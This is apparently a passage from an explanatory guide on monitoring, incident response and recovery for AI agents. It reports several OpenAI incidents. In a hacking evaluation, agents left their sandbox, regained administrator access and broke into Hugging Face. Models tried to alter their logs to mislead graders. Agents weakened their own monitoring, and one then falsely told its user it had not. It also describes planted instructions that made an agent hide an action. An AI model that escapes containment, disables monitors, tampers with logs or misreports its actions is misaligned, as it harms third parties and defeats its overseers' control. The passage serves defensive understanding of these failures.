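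Unlike a check on a single action, later review lets the monitor examine the whole sequence. It could detect, for example, that two permitted payments of £450 settle a single £900 bill. After its long-running model got around several restrictions, OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity.

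### The Hugging Face incident

An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, agents left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, shows that people at the company had seen warning signs weeks earlier.

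| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | The leaders who later handled the July response did not learn how significant this was. |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking evaluation. | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required. |
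| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of a shared service. | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. |
| 8–13 July | Agents regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face. | OpenAI did not detect the break-in. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led responders to the agents' activity. | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and connected the activity to Hugging Face. |

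The security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the responders correctly identified which evaluation was responsible, but they made the mistake of letting it continue. An evaluation of hacking ability is supposed to produce suspicious activity, which may have made the alert easier to dismiss. In early July, responders closed the route they had found, but agents soon found another.

OpenAI had turned off several of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and its monitors of model reasoning did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident, and the June alert had not prevented anything even though it gave the company two weeks' warning.

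OpenAI has therefore also changed how people should respond to alerts. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They should now pause even if they are uncertain, whereas in June the evaluation continued. This rule will interrupt some harmless work. OpenAI is also building software to end an evaluation if nobody answers the alert.

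Agents that could not finish their tasks did much of the damage. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI now does more training that rewards models for recognising a broken or impossible task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

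### Agents that weaken their monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One explanation is excessive persistence, in which an agent focuses on finishing the task and removes whatever seems to conflict with its instructions. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be what it calls "benign" over-persistence, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The other explanation is that the models tend to avoid oversight and look for reasons to justify doing so. Reuters reported that OpenAI was testing for this tendency and did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

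Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards before they weakened them. A careless but well-meaning agent could have done that, and so could one looking for an excuse to weaken them, so the known facts fit both explanations. Researchers could test between them by giving agents equally good reasons to remove a monitor and to remove some other component, then seeing whether they removed the monitor more often.

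Whether the agent is merely persistent or is avoiding oversight, a company can keep the monitor where the agent has no permission to change it. The difference matters more for how far people can trust the agent elsewhere. A merely persistent agent will probably leave monitoring alone when it doesn't interfere with the task, while an agent that avoids oversight may look for ways to evade monitoring even then.

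### Recovery

Some harmful actions will get past every check, so the company also needs a way to reverse them. If the office agent moves the nine drafts to a recycle bin, the clerk can restore them. A backup protects against permanent deletion only if the agent cannot use its credentials to delete the backup too. PocketOS got its database back because its hosting company kept separate disaster backups.

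Copies also have to last longer than it takes to notice the damage. A 48-hour undo window would be enough if the clerk noticed the next morning that a brochure was gone, but not if a colleague looked for it a month later. At OpenAI, more than three weeks passed between the June alert and the discovery of the break-in.

Publication is especially hard to reverse. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its long-running agent had posted on GitHub, but several other participants in the benchmark had already seen them and used the method in their own entries. Actions like this need a check beforehand because restoring a backup cannot undo them.

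Restoring the data may not remove the access that an agent gained. After the Hugging Face incident, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. Before that, on 19 July, agents running on a different model had found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access, according to OpenAI. If the office agent had used a director's password, the company would have to change that password as well as reverse the payment.

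The company needs a record of what ran to know what to reverse. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and companies using agents keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agents' tools for investigators. A useful log for the office agent would include each tool call with its arguments, the credential it used, who or what approved it, and the result. OpenAI's alerts can't replace this log because they may give no reason and are not a complete history.

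The agent should not be able to edit its own logs. OpenAI found that models in the Hugging Face incident had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to mislead automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that reached the graders and monitors. Even an intact log of tool calls mostly records what the agent requested and what the tools returned, so investigators should compare it with records from the bank, file server or other system that carried out the action.

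The agent's own report is weaker evidence. One agent in OpenAI's October cases removed the monitor and then told its user that it had not. Planted instructions can also make an agent conceal an action, as they did in the Gray Swan competition. An honest report can also be wrong, for instance if a summary has replaced the relevant steps in the agent's context. If the office agent reports a single payment of £480 to Harlow Print, the clerk should still check the bank statement.
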